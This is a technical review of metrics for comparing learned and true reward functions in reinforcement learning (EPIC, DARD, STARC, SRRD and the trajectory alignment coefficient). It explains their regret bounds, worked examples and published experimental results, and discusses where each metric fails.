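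Each factor in the bound comes from a step in the proof. The EPIC distance is half the root-mean-square gap between the two rewards after each is canonicalised and divided by its own root-mean-square size, so the average absolute gap is at most $2D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}$. A policy can encounter the badly scored transitions up to $K$ times as often as they occurred in the test, which raises the possible gap at each step to $2K D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}$. Summing over the discounted steps divides this by $1-\gamma$. Regret compares two policies, and the return computed with the wrong reward can be off by that amount for each, so the bound doubles to $4K D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}/(1-\gamma)$. Undoing the division by size multiplies this by the root-mean-square size of the canonical $R_A$, which is at most $4\|R_A\|_2$.

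The bound guarantees that regret goes to zero as the distance does, but it is very loose. If the two-state agent has two actions, one for going to each state, there are eight combinations of state, action and next state. The best policy soon makes the same transition at every step, so uniform coverage needs $K = 8$. With $\|R_A\|_2 = 0.71$, the bound is about 905 times the EPIC distance, while the worst possible regret is only 10 (from earning nothing instead of 1 per step forever). The bound is therefore informative only when the distance is below 0.011, which corresponds to a correlation above 0.9997. Using the canonical reward's actual size of 0.5 instead of the cruder $4\|R_A\|_2$ raises the distance threshold to 0.06.

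The bound also depends on shaping, although the distance doesn't. If $R_B$ from the table were the true reward, the bound would be ten times weaker for the same policies and regret, because the root-mean-square size of $R_B$ is ten times that of $R_A$. *STARC* (2023) later proved that no distance of EPIC's type meets a stricter standard for bounding regret.

EPIC distance gives no matching lower bound on regret. If the environment moves to a random state whatever the agent does, all policies earn the same and the regret is zero for any pair of rewards. A large EPIC distance therefore means that the learned reward could cause regret in some environment, but not necessarily in the one at hand.

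A small gridworld shows why this can still be useful. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards, Path and Cliff, on a 3×3 grid. When every move succeeds, both have the same optimal policy, so a tester who only watched trained agents could mistake them for the same reward, but the EPIC distance between them is 0.27. The difference matters when the floor is slippery. The best policy for Cliff then takes the top row, despite a penalty of 1, because the middle row risks a fall with a penalty of 4.

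### Two alternatives to canonicalisation

Nobody had compared reward functions directly before, so Gleave's team built two rival distances as baselines.

Episode Return Correlation (ERC) sums each reward function over whole episodes and computes the Pearson distance between the totals. It is easy to implement, and shaping doesn't affect it if all episodes start in the same state and run long enough. If the starting state is random, shaping can change the distance. In the two-state example, returns under $R_A$ lie between 0 and 10, and $R_B$ lowers the return by 10 only for episodes that start in state 2. The two sets of returns are then not perfectly correlated, even though the rewards are equivalent.

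Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC) searches the rewards equivalent to $R_A$ for the one with the smallest raw gap to $R_B$, then divides that gap by the one an all-zero reward would leave. Like EPIC, it ignores shaping and scale in principle, but the distance from $R_A$ to $R_B$ may differ from the distance from $R_B$ to $R_A$. In practice, the search uses gradient descent on a neural network that represents the potential, and it often stops before reaching the smallest gap.

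Both faults appear in PointMass, a task in which an agent moves along a line towards a target. For a pair of equivalent rewards, EPIC gave a distance below 0.001, ERC gave 0.56 and NPEC gave 0.58. The next table shows the resources needed for 25 comparisons among five reward functions on this task.

| Method | Time | Widest 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC, 4,096 samples | 17 seconds | 0.023 |
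| EPIC, 32,768 samples | 1 h 52 min | 0.006 |
| ERC | 23 min | 0.016 |
| NPEC | 8 h 16 min | 0.316 |
| Training policies instead | 4 h 6 min | – |

ERC did have one success, in Hopper, a task with a one-legged robot. Some of the rewards were for running and others for backflips, either forwards or backwards. EPIC put every running reward about 0.71 from every backflip reward, as if they had nothing in common, while ERC gave smaller distances to pairs that favoured the same direction. The paper still advises against using ERC alone, because shaping can change its distances to almost any value.

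### The PointMaze experiment

The main test of whether EPIC predicts regret used PointMaze, in which an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave's team trained four reward models on data generated from the true reward. One fitted the reward values directly and one learned from comparisons between trajectories. The other two used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), one with only states as input and the other with states and actions. AIRL trains a reward model to distinguish expert demonstrations from the behaviour of a policy (the generator), which learns at the same time to score well on that reward.

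The researchers measured each model's distance from the true reward on three coverage distributions: rollouts of a random policy, rollouts of an expert, and a mixture that switched between the two at random moments. They then trained new policies on each reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved, and scored those policies with the true reward. Returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

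| Reward used for training | EPIC ×1000, random | Expert | Mixture | True return, first maze | Second maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to reward values | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
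| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Of the four learned rewards, the two with small EPIC distances from the true reward produced good policies in both mazes, and the two with large distances produced bad ones. The EPIC distances also ranked the four in the same order on all three coverage distributions. NPEC distances varied much more with the distribution. By NPEC, the states-only AIRL reward was 96 times as far from the truth as the comparison-based one under random rollouts, but only twice as far under expert rollouts.

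Four reward models that fall into two obvious groups are weak evidence that EPIC distance predicts regret. More evidence comes from measurements of the reward models at intermediate stages of training, where distance and regret also rose and fell together. The results show little about smaller differences between reward models. In the second maze, for example, policies trained on the comparison-based reward beat policies trained on the true reward, so return also depends on how well policy training happened to go.

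In the first maze, the AIRL generators earned returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as policies trained on the true reward. But new policies trained from scratch on the finished reward models scored −27.3 and −30.7. The learned rewards were probably reasonable on the transitions the generators made by the end of training, but not on the poor ones a new policy makes while learning. EPIC detected this because its coverage included transitions the generators rarely made.

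The problem also occurs outside AIRL. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) learned rewards from comparisons for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They varied how long the policy trained between rounds of data collection. With more training, that policy did better, but new policies trained on the finished reward did worse. Almost all the comparisons had come to show good running, so the reward model provided little useful guidance for an untrained policy. In a small two-room environment, a single reward network sometimes gave spuriously high scores in the room that the original policy rarely entered, and some new policies earned almost nothing. Averaging five networks removed those failures, though McKinney and colleagues caution that this may not work at larger scale.

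### The Mirage reward

Mirage, the last row of the table, is a reward that Gleave's team designed to make these distances fail. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the real goal. A policy trained on Mirage should head for that spot, and its true returns of about −30 are as bad as those from the worst learned reward.

Random rollouts seldom reach the spot, so when they supplied the coverage, Mirage's distance from the true reward was only 0.017, smaller than that of any learned reward. Expert rollouts go straight to the goal and almost never touch the spot. With those, Mirage's distance was 0.00005, the same as for the true reward compared with itself, which is above zero only because of sampling noise. With a mixture of the two policies, the distance rose to 0.397, because the expert often steered the agent around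 the wall and the random policy then took over and wandered into the spot.

The confidence intervals contained a warning only under random coverage. Mirage's interval there ran from 3.5 to 35, because the estimate depended on whether a sample included a few rare transitions. The learned rewards had intervals within 1% of their means. Under expert coverage, Mirage's interval reached only 0.09 thousandths at its upper end and gave no warning.

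The bound explains the failure. A policy that learns to stay on the mirage spot makes transitions that hardly ever occur in expert rollouts, so $K$ is enormous and the bound guarantees nothing even when the distance is tiny. This is the same problem as the 1-in-1,000 flaw. The mixture worked because a half-expert, half-random agent would stumble on the mirage spot, but it would have missed a spot that was harder to reach.

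More coverage isn't always better. Gleave and colleagues warn in their slides that narrow coverage overestimates similarity and broad coverage underestimates it, because a broad distribution counts disagreements over transitions that no policy will make. When the researchers filled in the components of states and next states at random, which produces physically impossible jumps, the distance of the reward fitted to true values rose from 0.036 to 0.398. Mirage still scored 0.06, because even this very broad distribution almost never landed near the spot. The paper recommends covering all plausible transitions. Under the bound, the ones that matter most are those of the policy that the learned reward will eventually produce, and that policy doesn't exist yet when the test takes place.

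### When a small distance predicts little

Researchers still use EPIC when they can compute the true reward. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses it to show that fine-tuning brings the rewards of vision-language models, which process images and text together, closer to the ground truth. A survey, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), treats a lower EPIC distance as a sign of a better reward model.

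*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found a case where this fails. It studies systems in which a language model writes a reward function as code, trains a policy on it, and revises the code based on the result. The researchers ran four such systems on 14 robot tasks and measured the EPIC distance between each round's best reward and the task's reference reward. The distances were about 0.2 to 0.3 on one group of tasks and 0.3 to 0.45 on the other, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for random rewards, so the written rewards were clearly related to the reference. But the distance had no overall connection with how well the trained policies did. The rank correlations were −0.08 and +0.08, though they reached 0.4 in either direction on single tasks.

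Several things could explain this. All the coverage came from competent policies, the same choice that made Mirage look perfect. The study also measured only the best reward from each round, so most of the very bad ones, which a distance separates most easily, had dropped out. EPIC is designed to ignore shaping, but shaping affects how much a policy learns before its training ends. The reference rewards were also flawed. On other tasks in the study, some policies scored well on them by moving in ways that human raters found unnatural.

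So EPIC can distinguish rewards that resemble the true reward from rewards that don't, but there is little evidence that it can rank several that are all moderately close to it.

### Testing against a stand-in

EPIC needs the true reward for every sampled transition and for every draw in the averages around it. The reward-design study used modest samples of 1,024 transitions, with 128 draws for each average, which still requires about 260,000 values if no state repeats. People can't supply that many labels, and they can't sensibly rate a transition in which a robot teleports across the room.

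Gleave's team suggests using a stand-in reward $R_P$, which a benchmark's builders fit once to a large set of labels. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality: going from one reward to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. If the stand-in lies within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward $R$, then for any learned reward $\hat R$,

$$D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(\hat R, R) \le D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(\hat R, R_P) + \varepsilon.$$

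The stand-in's builders collect the labels once, and anyone can then test any number of reward models against it without querying the true reward again. Suppose the stand-in is within 0.1 of the true reward and a new reward model is 0.2 from the stand-in. By the triangle inequality, the new model is between 0.1 and 0.3 from the true reward. Equivalently, if the stand-in has a correlation of at least 0.98 with the true reward and the model has a correlation of 0.92 with the stand-in, the correlation between the model and the true reward is guaranteed only to be at least 0.82.

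The argument depends on knowing $\varepsilon$, but measuring $\varepsilon$ requires true rewards for the same kinds of transition where the stand-in was meant to replace them. A small labelled sample can give an estimate, but only for the coverage distribution it came from. If the stand-in has its own mirage somewhere the sample missed, the estimate of $\varepsilon$ will be tiny, and a learned reward with the same mirage will pass the check.

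When no trusted reward is available, the paper suggests comparing reward models with one another. If models from different methods and data cluster together, the larger clusters are more likely to be right, on the reasoning that several methods reached the same answer independently. Reward models that share a base model or training data aren't independent in this way.

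## Later distance metrics and what each repairs

EPIC's averages include impossible transitions, on which a learned reward can take almost any value. Later metrics still canonicalise rewards before comparing them, but they change what the canonicalisation averages over.

### DARD

Wulfe and colleagues proposed DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance) in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*. It draws next states from a model of the environment instead of from the whole state space:

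$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big].$$

Here $S'$ is a state the agent could reach from $s$, and $S''$ is a state it could reach from $s'$. The potentials of $s$ and $s'$ cancel as they do in EPIC. The first two averages bring in the potentials of $S'$ and $S''$, and the last term removes them. The distance is EPIC's Pearson distance between the two transformed rewards.

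The last term still includes some impossible transitions, because $S''$ follows $s'$ rather than $S'$. Suppose an agent on a line can move one step left or right, and the transition under test goes from 0 to 1. Then $S'$ is −1 or 1 and $S''$ is 0 or 2, so one of the four combinations is a three-step jump from −1 to 2. EPIC, by comparison, would include jumps from one end of the line to the other.

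Wulfe's team tested DARD on Reacher, where a simulated robot arm must move its tip to a target. The next table lists each reward's distance from the true reward over random rollouts, and the true return of policies trained on it. Policies trained on the true reward earned 82.4.

| Reward used for training | EPIC ×1000 | DARD ×1000 | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward with shaping | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
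| Same, but noise on impossible transitions | 529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Regression, trained on shuffled states too | 27.3 | 30.9 | 80.4 |
| Regression | 182 | 49.7 | 82.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 165 | 63.5 | 32.8 |

Under EPIC, the comparison-based reward was slightly closer to the true reward than the regression reward was, although policies trained on the comparison-based reward earned less than half as much. The gap of 17 between the two EPIC distances could be chance, since their standard errors were about 11 and 4. It is safer to conclude that EPIC did not distinguish the two rewards than that it reliably reversed their order. DARD ranked them correctly, and its gap of 14 is less likely to be chance because the standard errors were about 2.

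The two regression rows show most clearly what went wrong. Both networks learned the same shaped reward, but one also trained on randomly paired states like those in EPIC's averages. Its EPIC distance was far smaller, while its policies did about as well. The contrast was even larger in Bouncing Balls, where an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding moving balls. EPIC gave 0.690 for ordinary regression, nearly the value for unrelated rewards, and 0.014 for the network with shuffled training data. (The researchers had deliberately chosen network inputs that behave badly on impossible transitions.)

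DARD works poorly when neighbouring transitions all earn nearly the same reward, because subtracting their average leaves little except the reward model's noise. This happened in PointMaze, where each step is tiny. Over random rollouts, DARD measured a distance of 0.195 between a regression reward and the true reward, compared with EPIC's 0.015. When Wulfe's team made each time step five times as long, DARD's distance fell to 0.016. They had also lengthened Reacher's time step and added a bonus for reaching the goal, so the table's Reacher results come from an environment adapted to suit DARD.

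DARD also needs a transition model. Learned models gave nearly the same distances as the simulators in most cases, but on expert rollouts in Reacher, their errors made the learned rewards look closer to the truth than they were. Computation grows with the number of actions. A grid of 8 values in each of two action dimensions has 64 actions, and the last term takes 4,096 reward evaluations per transition. With six dimensions, the same grid would take about 69 billion, so a tester would have to sample actions instead. The DARD paper also does not prove a bound on regret.

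### Rewards that differ only by chance

When actions have random outcomes, DARD and EPIC can both assign a nonzero distance to equivalent rewards. Suppose the agent in the earlier two-state environment can choose to go to state 1 or state 2, and each choice succeeds 90% of the time. The true reward gives 1 for arriving in state 2. A learned reward gives 1 for choosing to go there, wherever the agent ends up. Choosing state 2 earns an average of 0.9 under the true reward and 1 under the learned reward, while choosing state 1 earns 0.1 and 0. Multiplying the learned averages by 0.8 and adding 0.1 gives the true averages, so the two rewards rank all policies identically. But their correlation over random rollouts is only 0.8, and EPIC and DARD both give a distance of 0.32.

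The missing equivalence is S'-redistribution. Two rewards differ by S'-redistribution if they have the same average over next states for every state and action:

$$\mathbb{E}_{S' \sim T(s,a)}[R_1(s,a,S')] = \mathbb{E}_{S' \sim T(s,a)}[R_2(s,a,S')],$$

where $T(s,a)$ is the distribution of next states. Rewards on impossible transitions have no weight in these averages and can take any value. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards rank all policies of an environment in the same order exactly when they differ by shaping, positive scaling and S'-redistribution.

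STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that ignore all three. Skalse and colleagues define it in *STARC* as a procedure with three steps. A linear canonicalisation removes shaping and S'-redistribution, division by a norm removes scale, and a metric then measures the gap between the results. The simplest canonicalisation is value-adjusted levelling (VAL):

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S' \sim T(s,a)}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big].$$

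$V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under reward $R$ when the agent follows some fixed policy $\pi$, which can be a random one. Averaging over $S'$ removes redistribution. Shaping by a potential $\Phi$ lowers $V^\pi(s)$ by exactly $\Phi(s)$, so the value terms cancel the shaping.

In the two-state example, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a random $\pi$, the value is 5 in both states under either reward. VAL turns the true reward into 0.4 for choosing state 2 and −0.4 for choosing state 1, and the learned reward into 0.5 and −0.5. Dividing each transformed reward by its size makes the two identical, so the distance is 0.

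For a language model that answers prompts in a single step, VAL subtracts the average score of $\pi$'s answers to the same prompt, so it avoids EPIC's problem of mixing in answers to other prompts.

A common version of STARC takes half the L2 distance (the ordinary straight-line distance) between normalised rewards, so its values run from 0 for the same ranking of policies to 1 for the opposite ranking. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) puts unrelated rewards at about 0.5 and says almost all pairs lie near that value. By the formula, though, perpendicular vectors of length 1 are $\sqrt{2}$ apart. Half of that is 0.71, the same as EPIC's value for uncorrelated rewards, so a distance of 0.5 indicates some resemblance.

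### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues set two requirements for a reward distance. Write $\Delta_R$ for the gap between the highest and lowest expected returns that any policies earn under $R$. A distance $d$ is sound if some constant $U$ satisfies

$$G_{R_1}(\pi_1) - G_{R_1}(\pi_2) \le U \, \Delta_{R_1} \, d(R_1, R_2)$$

for all pairs of rewards, and all pairs of policies in which $\pi_2$ earns at least as much as $\pi_1$ under $R_2$. In practice, $R_1$ would be the true reward and $R_2$ the learned one, and training would have moved the policy from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$. The inequality limits how much true reward the move can lose, as a share of everything there was to gain or lose. It covers policies from unfinished training as well as optimal ones.

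A distance is complete if some positive constant $L$ gives a matching lower bound on regret. For any two rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$, there must be two policies such that the second scores at least as high as the first under $R_2$, but moving from the first to the second has regret of at least $L \, \Delta_{R_1} \, d(R_1,R_2)$. A small distance guarantees low regret if the metric is sound, and a large distance guarantees that high regret is possible in that environment if the metric is complete, though training may still find a good policy.

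All STARC metrics satisfy both requirements when states and actions are finite. EPIC has a regret bound but isn't sound, because its bound multiplies the distance by the size of the true reward, $\|R_A\|_2$, rather than by its range, $\Delta_{R_A}$. The two can be very different. Suppose the agent lands in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, whatever it does. The true and learned rewards both give 10 for landing in state 2 and −10 for landing in state 1, but the true reward adds 0.1 for pressing the left button, while the learned reward adds 0.1 for pressing the right one.

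The random part dominates both rewards, so their correlation is 0.99995 and their EPIC distance is 0.005. But the agent controls only the button, and the better button under one reward is the worse one under the other. With $\gamma = 0.9$, following the learned reward loses 1 unit of return, which is the most the agent could gain by its choice of button. EPIC's bound on this loss holds, but it is at least 16. DARD's distance is also 0.005, while STARC's is 1, the maximum.

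Soundness and completeness together nearly determine the metric. Any two distances $d_1$ and $d_2$ that have both properties are bilipschitz equivalent, meaning that there are positive constants $\ell$ and $u$ with

$$\ell \, d_1(R_1,R_2) \le d_2(R_1,R_2) \le u \, d_1(R_1,R_2).$$

The two distances agree on which rewards are equivalent, and when one shrinks to zero the other does too, but they can disagree about which of two imperfect rewards is better. If $d_2$ can be one to three times $d_1$, two reward models at distances of 0.1 and 0.2 under $d_1$ could be at 0.3 and 0.2 under $d_2$. The constants also depend on the environment, and $U$ can be large. One wrongly scored transition among a million barely changes an L2 distance, but it can determine where the optimal policy goes. STARC therefore doesn't remove the problem that EPIC had with Mirage, the reward with one hidden false peak.

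The result also depends on measuring regret as the worst case over all pairs of policies. Two rewards can have the same optimal policies but rank poor policies differently, and a STARC metric assigns a nonzero distance between them. That is useful if training may stop early, but too strict if the developer is confident of reaching the optimum.

### How well the distances track regret

Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, and random rewards for each. For 49,152 pairs of rewards, they compared the distance between the two rewards with the regret from optimising one when the other was true.

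| Metric | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC with VAL and the L2 norm | 0.856 |
| STARC with VAL and the L1 norm | 0.873 |

Squaring the correlations shows that EPIC accounts for about 61% of the variation in regret and STARC for 73 to 76%. The L1 norm adds up absolute values, so a few large entries count for less than under L2. The researchers tried 223 combinations of canonicalisation, norm and metric. With the norm and metric held fixed, VAL beat EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of 42 cases. The norm and metric matter too. EPIC's canonicalisation had a correlation of 0.052 when combined with norms that use only the largest entry.

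These rewards were exact functions defined on every transition, so the test left out the erratic network scores that DARD was designed to avoid. That may be why DARD hardly improved on EPIC. The environment was also small enough for the researchers to compute VAL exactly.

### When STARC has to be estimated

In a large environment, a tester has to approximate $V^\pi$ with a neural network and estimate the averages by sampling. Skalse and colleagues did this in their own version of Reacher. They did not halve the L2 distance, so the exact values run from 0 to 2. The true reward and a shaped copy of it should be at distance 0, but the estimate was about 0.90.

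They suggest that all noise counts as distance because the calculation adds up absolute values. That can't be the whole explanation, because the estimate for the exact opposite of the true reward was too small, at 1.71 instead of 2. On this scale, a distance $d$ corresponds to a similarity of $1 - d^2/2$ between the canonical rewards. The shaped copy therefore has a similarity of 0.60 instead of 1, and the opposite reward has −0.46 instead of −1. Noise seems to have pulled both towards 0, the value for unrelated rewards. The value network is a likely source of this noise, since it has to reproduce the potential to cancel it, and any error stays in the canonical reward.

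Skalse's team considered the estimates good enough for ranking rewards, and those for Reacher were in the expected order. A 2026 test shows that such estimates can rank rewards wrongly. In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, Wang, Ou and colleagues used STARC as a baseline for their own measure. They altered the true rewards for HalfCheetah, a running robot, and DoorKey, a grid game in which the agent must fetch a key and open a door. The next table shows the estimated distance of each altered version from the true reward.

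| Altered reward | HalfCheetah | DoorKey |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping only | 0.67 | 1.32 |
| Small bonus for a second goal | 0.25 | 1.66 |
| Large bonus for a second goal | 0.81 | 1.73 |
| Random (HalfCheetah) or constant (DoorKey) | 1.89 | 1.60 |

In HalfCheetah, the harmlessly shaped reward was estimated to be further from the true reward than one with a small bonus for an unrelated goal, so anyone choosing between them by this estimate would have picked the wrong one. In DoorKey, the shaped reward was the closest of the four, but a constant reward, which gives no guidance, came out closer than the reward with a small bonus. A constant reward has a canonical form of zero everywhere, so if the estimate contains any noise, dividing by the norm scales that noise up to a norm of 1.

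A tester can measure this error before using the metric by adding random shaping to the true reward and estimating the distance between the shaped reward and the original, which should be almost 0. If the estimate is 0.9, similar distances between learned rewards and the true reward mean little. The added shaping should be about as strong as the shaping expected in the learned rewards, because a value network that cancels weak shaping well may not do so for strong shaping.

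### SRRD and sparsely sampled transitions

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* considers distance metrics particularly suitable for datasets that already contain true rewards, because the tester then doesn't need to train a policy. But such a dataset usually covers few of the transitions needed for the averages. For example, a 10×10 grid has 10,000 ordered pairs of cells, but an agent that can only step to a neighbouring cell can make fewer than 400 different moves.

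Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, show that missing transitions make EPIC sensitive to potential shaping. They repeatedly shaped the same constant reward with random potentials in an eight-state environment and computed EPIC's canonical reward for one transition. With every transition available, the value was always the same. With about 33% missing, its standard deviation was 2.84, and with 77% missing it was 7.36. The usual estimator divides by the number of transitions there would be if none were missing, so a missing reward counts as zero and the potentials no longer cancel.

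Their metric, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), uses a longer canonicalisation:

$$\begin{aligned} C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s,S_2) &+ \gamma\big[m(s',S_1) - m(S_2,S_6) + m(S_3,S_6) - m(S_3,S_4)\big] \\ &+ \gamma^2\big[m(S_1,S_5) - m(S_4,S_5)\big]. \end{aligned}$$

Here $m(X,Y)$ is the average reward for moving from a state in $X$ to a state in $Y$. $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the states that follow $s'$ and $s$, and $S_5$ and $S_6$ are the states that follow $S_1$ and $S_2$. $S_3$ contains all starting states in the dataset, and $S_4$ contains all the states that follow them. All the potentials cancel. Every term except $m(S_3,S_6)$ and $m(S_4,S_5)$ uses transitions of the kind the dataset contains. Those two terms require transitions between states that may not be connected, but the definitions make it likely that some of these transitions are in the data.

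The theoretical case for SRRD is weaker than its error bounds suggest. Nyanhongo and colleagues define relative error as the shaping left after canonicalisation, divided by $nZ$, where $n$ is the number of terms in the formula and $Z$ is the largest absolute reward. With $M$ as the largest potential, they prove upper bounds of $M/(3Z)$ for SRRD, $2M/(3Z)$ for DARD and $M/Z$ for EPIC. But SRRD's formula has eight terms, while the other two have four. If $n$ counts every term, multiplying by $nZ$ gives upper bounds on the leftover shaping itself of $8M/3$ for both SRRD and DARD, and $4M$ for EPIC. SRRD's advantage over DARD in the theorem would then come entirely from dividing by a larger $n$.

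The experiments are better evidence. They used separate samples from a reward and a shaped copy of it, on 20×20 grids, and measured how close each metric came to 0. SRRD approached 0 at lower coverage than DARD or EPIC. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, coverage stayed below 10%, and EPIC did almost as badly as a plain correlation without canonicalisation.

The researchers also used the metrics to identify which agent had produced a reward function, by finding the known agents' rewards most similar to it. Over 28 combinations of task and reward type, accuracy averaged 67.3% for plain correlation, 69.9% for EPIC, 70.0% for DARD and 73.6% for SRRD. SRRD's lead was largest when the researchers had deliberately added shaping. In neither experiment did they measure the true return of a policy trained on a learned reward. A theorem shows that regret goes to zero as the SRRD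 distance does, but they did not test whether moderate distances predict regret.

SRRD takes about as much computation as DARD, and the amount grows in proportion to the number of test transitions times the square of the number of samples used for each average. Nyanhongo's team left STARC out of its comparisons because computing value functions can take as much computation as training a policy, which direct comparison is supposed to avoid. This objection is only partly right, because VAL needs the values of just one fixed policy, which may be random, and never has to search for a better one. But it does need those values for every reward model under test, and the errors in Reacher and HalfCheetah show that approximations requiring little computation may not be accurate enough.

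### Should the distance depend on the dynamics?

Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC to ignore the environment's dynamics, so that its regret bound also applies if the policy later runs under different dynamics. On this view, a learned reward that is wrong only on impossible transitions is still worse, because those transitions may become possible. Wulfe and colleagues accept that this can justify calling two rewards different, but restrict DARD to settings where the dynamics will stay much the same. *STARC* argues that dependence on the dynamics is not a real limitation, because a tester who cares about another environment can compute the distance with that environment's dynamics.

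That answer requires knowing the other environment precisely. Skalse and Abate prove that for any change in the dynamics, however small, there are rewards that are equivalent before the change and at the maximum distance after it. The same is true of almost any change in the discount factor. In the button example, one such pair is a reward that gives only the 0.1 for pressing left and a reward that also gives 10 or −10 for the landing state. While the two landing states are equally likely whichever button is pressed, pressing left is best under both rewards, and their STARC distance is 0. If the right button instead leads to state 2 in 51% of cases, pressing right earns 0.2 on average under the second reward, while pressing left still earns 0.1. The best button then differs between the two rewards, and their STARC distance jumps to 1. Their EPIC distance is about 0.71 with or without the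 change, provided EPIC's coverage weights all combinations equally.

EPIC's large distance would have been a useful warning here, but a false alarm if the coin had stayed fair. In the earlier version, where both rewards included the landing payments, EPIC gave a distance of 0.005 between rewards that disagreed completely about the only thing the agent controlled. A small EPIC distance can therefore be misleading even though EPIC ignores the dynamics. There is a stronger case for using the deployment dynamics when the tester knows them, and repeating the calculation with slightly altered dynamics to see whether the distance changes much.

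| What the tester has | Where the policy will run | Reasonable choice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small environment with exact dynamics | The same environment | STARC, computed exactly | A slight change in dynamics can undo a small distance |
| A simulator in which neighbouring transitions earn clearly different rewards | The same dynamics | DARD | No regret bound, and a high cost with many actions |
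| A simulator in which rewards change very little from step to step | The same dynamics | EPIC, or estimated STARC if a shaped copy of the truth comes out near 0 | Bad network scores on impossible transitions, or sampling noise |
| A fixed log of transitions with true rewards | Similar dynamics | SRRD | Little evidence about regret |
| Simulators for several possible environments | One of them | STARC or DARD in each, keeping the largest distance | The real environment may not be among them |
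| True rewards for any transition, possible or not | Unknown dynamics | EPIC with broad coverage | Outcomes the agent can't control may hide a disagreement |
| Several scored answers to each prompt | Single-step answering | Correlation after subtracting each prompt's average score | The sample may lack the answers that optimisation will find |

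## Checks that need only rankings of behaviour

All the distance metrics need the true reward of individual transitions. For many tasks nobody can supply it, but people can still watch two drives and say which was better. A reward model also ranks drives by the returns it gives them, so a tester can compare its ranking with the human one. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a score for this comparison called the trajectory alignment coefficient.

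### The trajectory alignment coefficient

A person compares pairs of trajectories, and the tester computes each trajectory's return under the reward model. The coefficient is Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between rankings:

$$\sigma_{\mathrm{TAC}} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}.$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward model order the same way, and $Q$ is the number they order in opposite ways. $X_0$ is the number of pairs that only the reward model ties, and $Y_0$ is the number that only the person ties. The result ranges from −1 to 1. The person doesn't have to compare every pair.

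Suppose a person ranks five trajectories A, B, C, D, E from best to worst, and a reward model gives them returns of 9, 10, 6, 2 and 2. Of the ten pairs, the model reverses A and B, ties D and E, and gets the other eight right:

$$\frac{8 - 1}{\sqrt{(8+1+1)(8+1+0)}} = \frac{7}{\sqrt{90}} \approx 0.74.$$

If the model had also put D above E, the score would be 0.80. It would also be 0.80 if the model had ranked A and B correctly and reversed only D and E. The coefficient counts these two errors equally, but only reversing A and B is likely to do harm, because it would lead a system that maximises the reward to choose B instead of A.

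*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) argues that the coefficient has an advantage over training a policy because it covers the whole ranking, not just the top. As with STARC, that coverage is useful mainly if training may stop early. It also requires many varied trajectories.

The coefficient can also compare policies with random outcomes, using their average returns. In an example from Muslimani's team, a reward function gives 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes one time in ten averages 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The reward function's ranking matches theirs on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is 0.67. If people had ranked only the safe drive, the parked car and the crash, it would have been 1.

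Multiplying the reward by a positive number never changes the coefficient. Potential shaping can change it, as it can change ERC, unless the two sides of every comparison have the same distribution of starting states and the trajectories are infinitely long. In the team's test environment, with 200 steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, shaping leaves 13% of the final state's potential in the return. Adding a constant to every step's reward can also change the ranking if trajectories differ in length. It is therefore safest to compare trajectories of equal length from the same starting state.

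### What practitioners did with it

The same team tested the coefficient on 11 people who work with reinforcement learning. The task was Hungry-Thirsty, a 4×4 grid in which an agent must find food but can't eat while thirsty. Participants saw 12 ranked trajectories and repeatedly chose between two reward functions. When they saw only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time. When they also saw the coefficient, they picked it 93% of the time, and their rating of mental workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. They also took about half as long, but this difference was not statistically significant, and the measured time excludes the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories.

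Most of the choices were between a usable reward and a useless one. In 11 of the 12 pairs of reward functions, policies trained on the worse reward earned an average return below 2, compared with 30 to 52 for policies trained on the better one and about 96 for an optimal policy. The study therefore shows that the coefficient helps people reject very bad rewards, but gives little evidence on whether it helps them choose between two decent ones.

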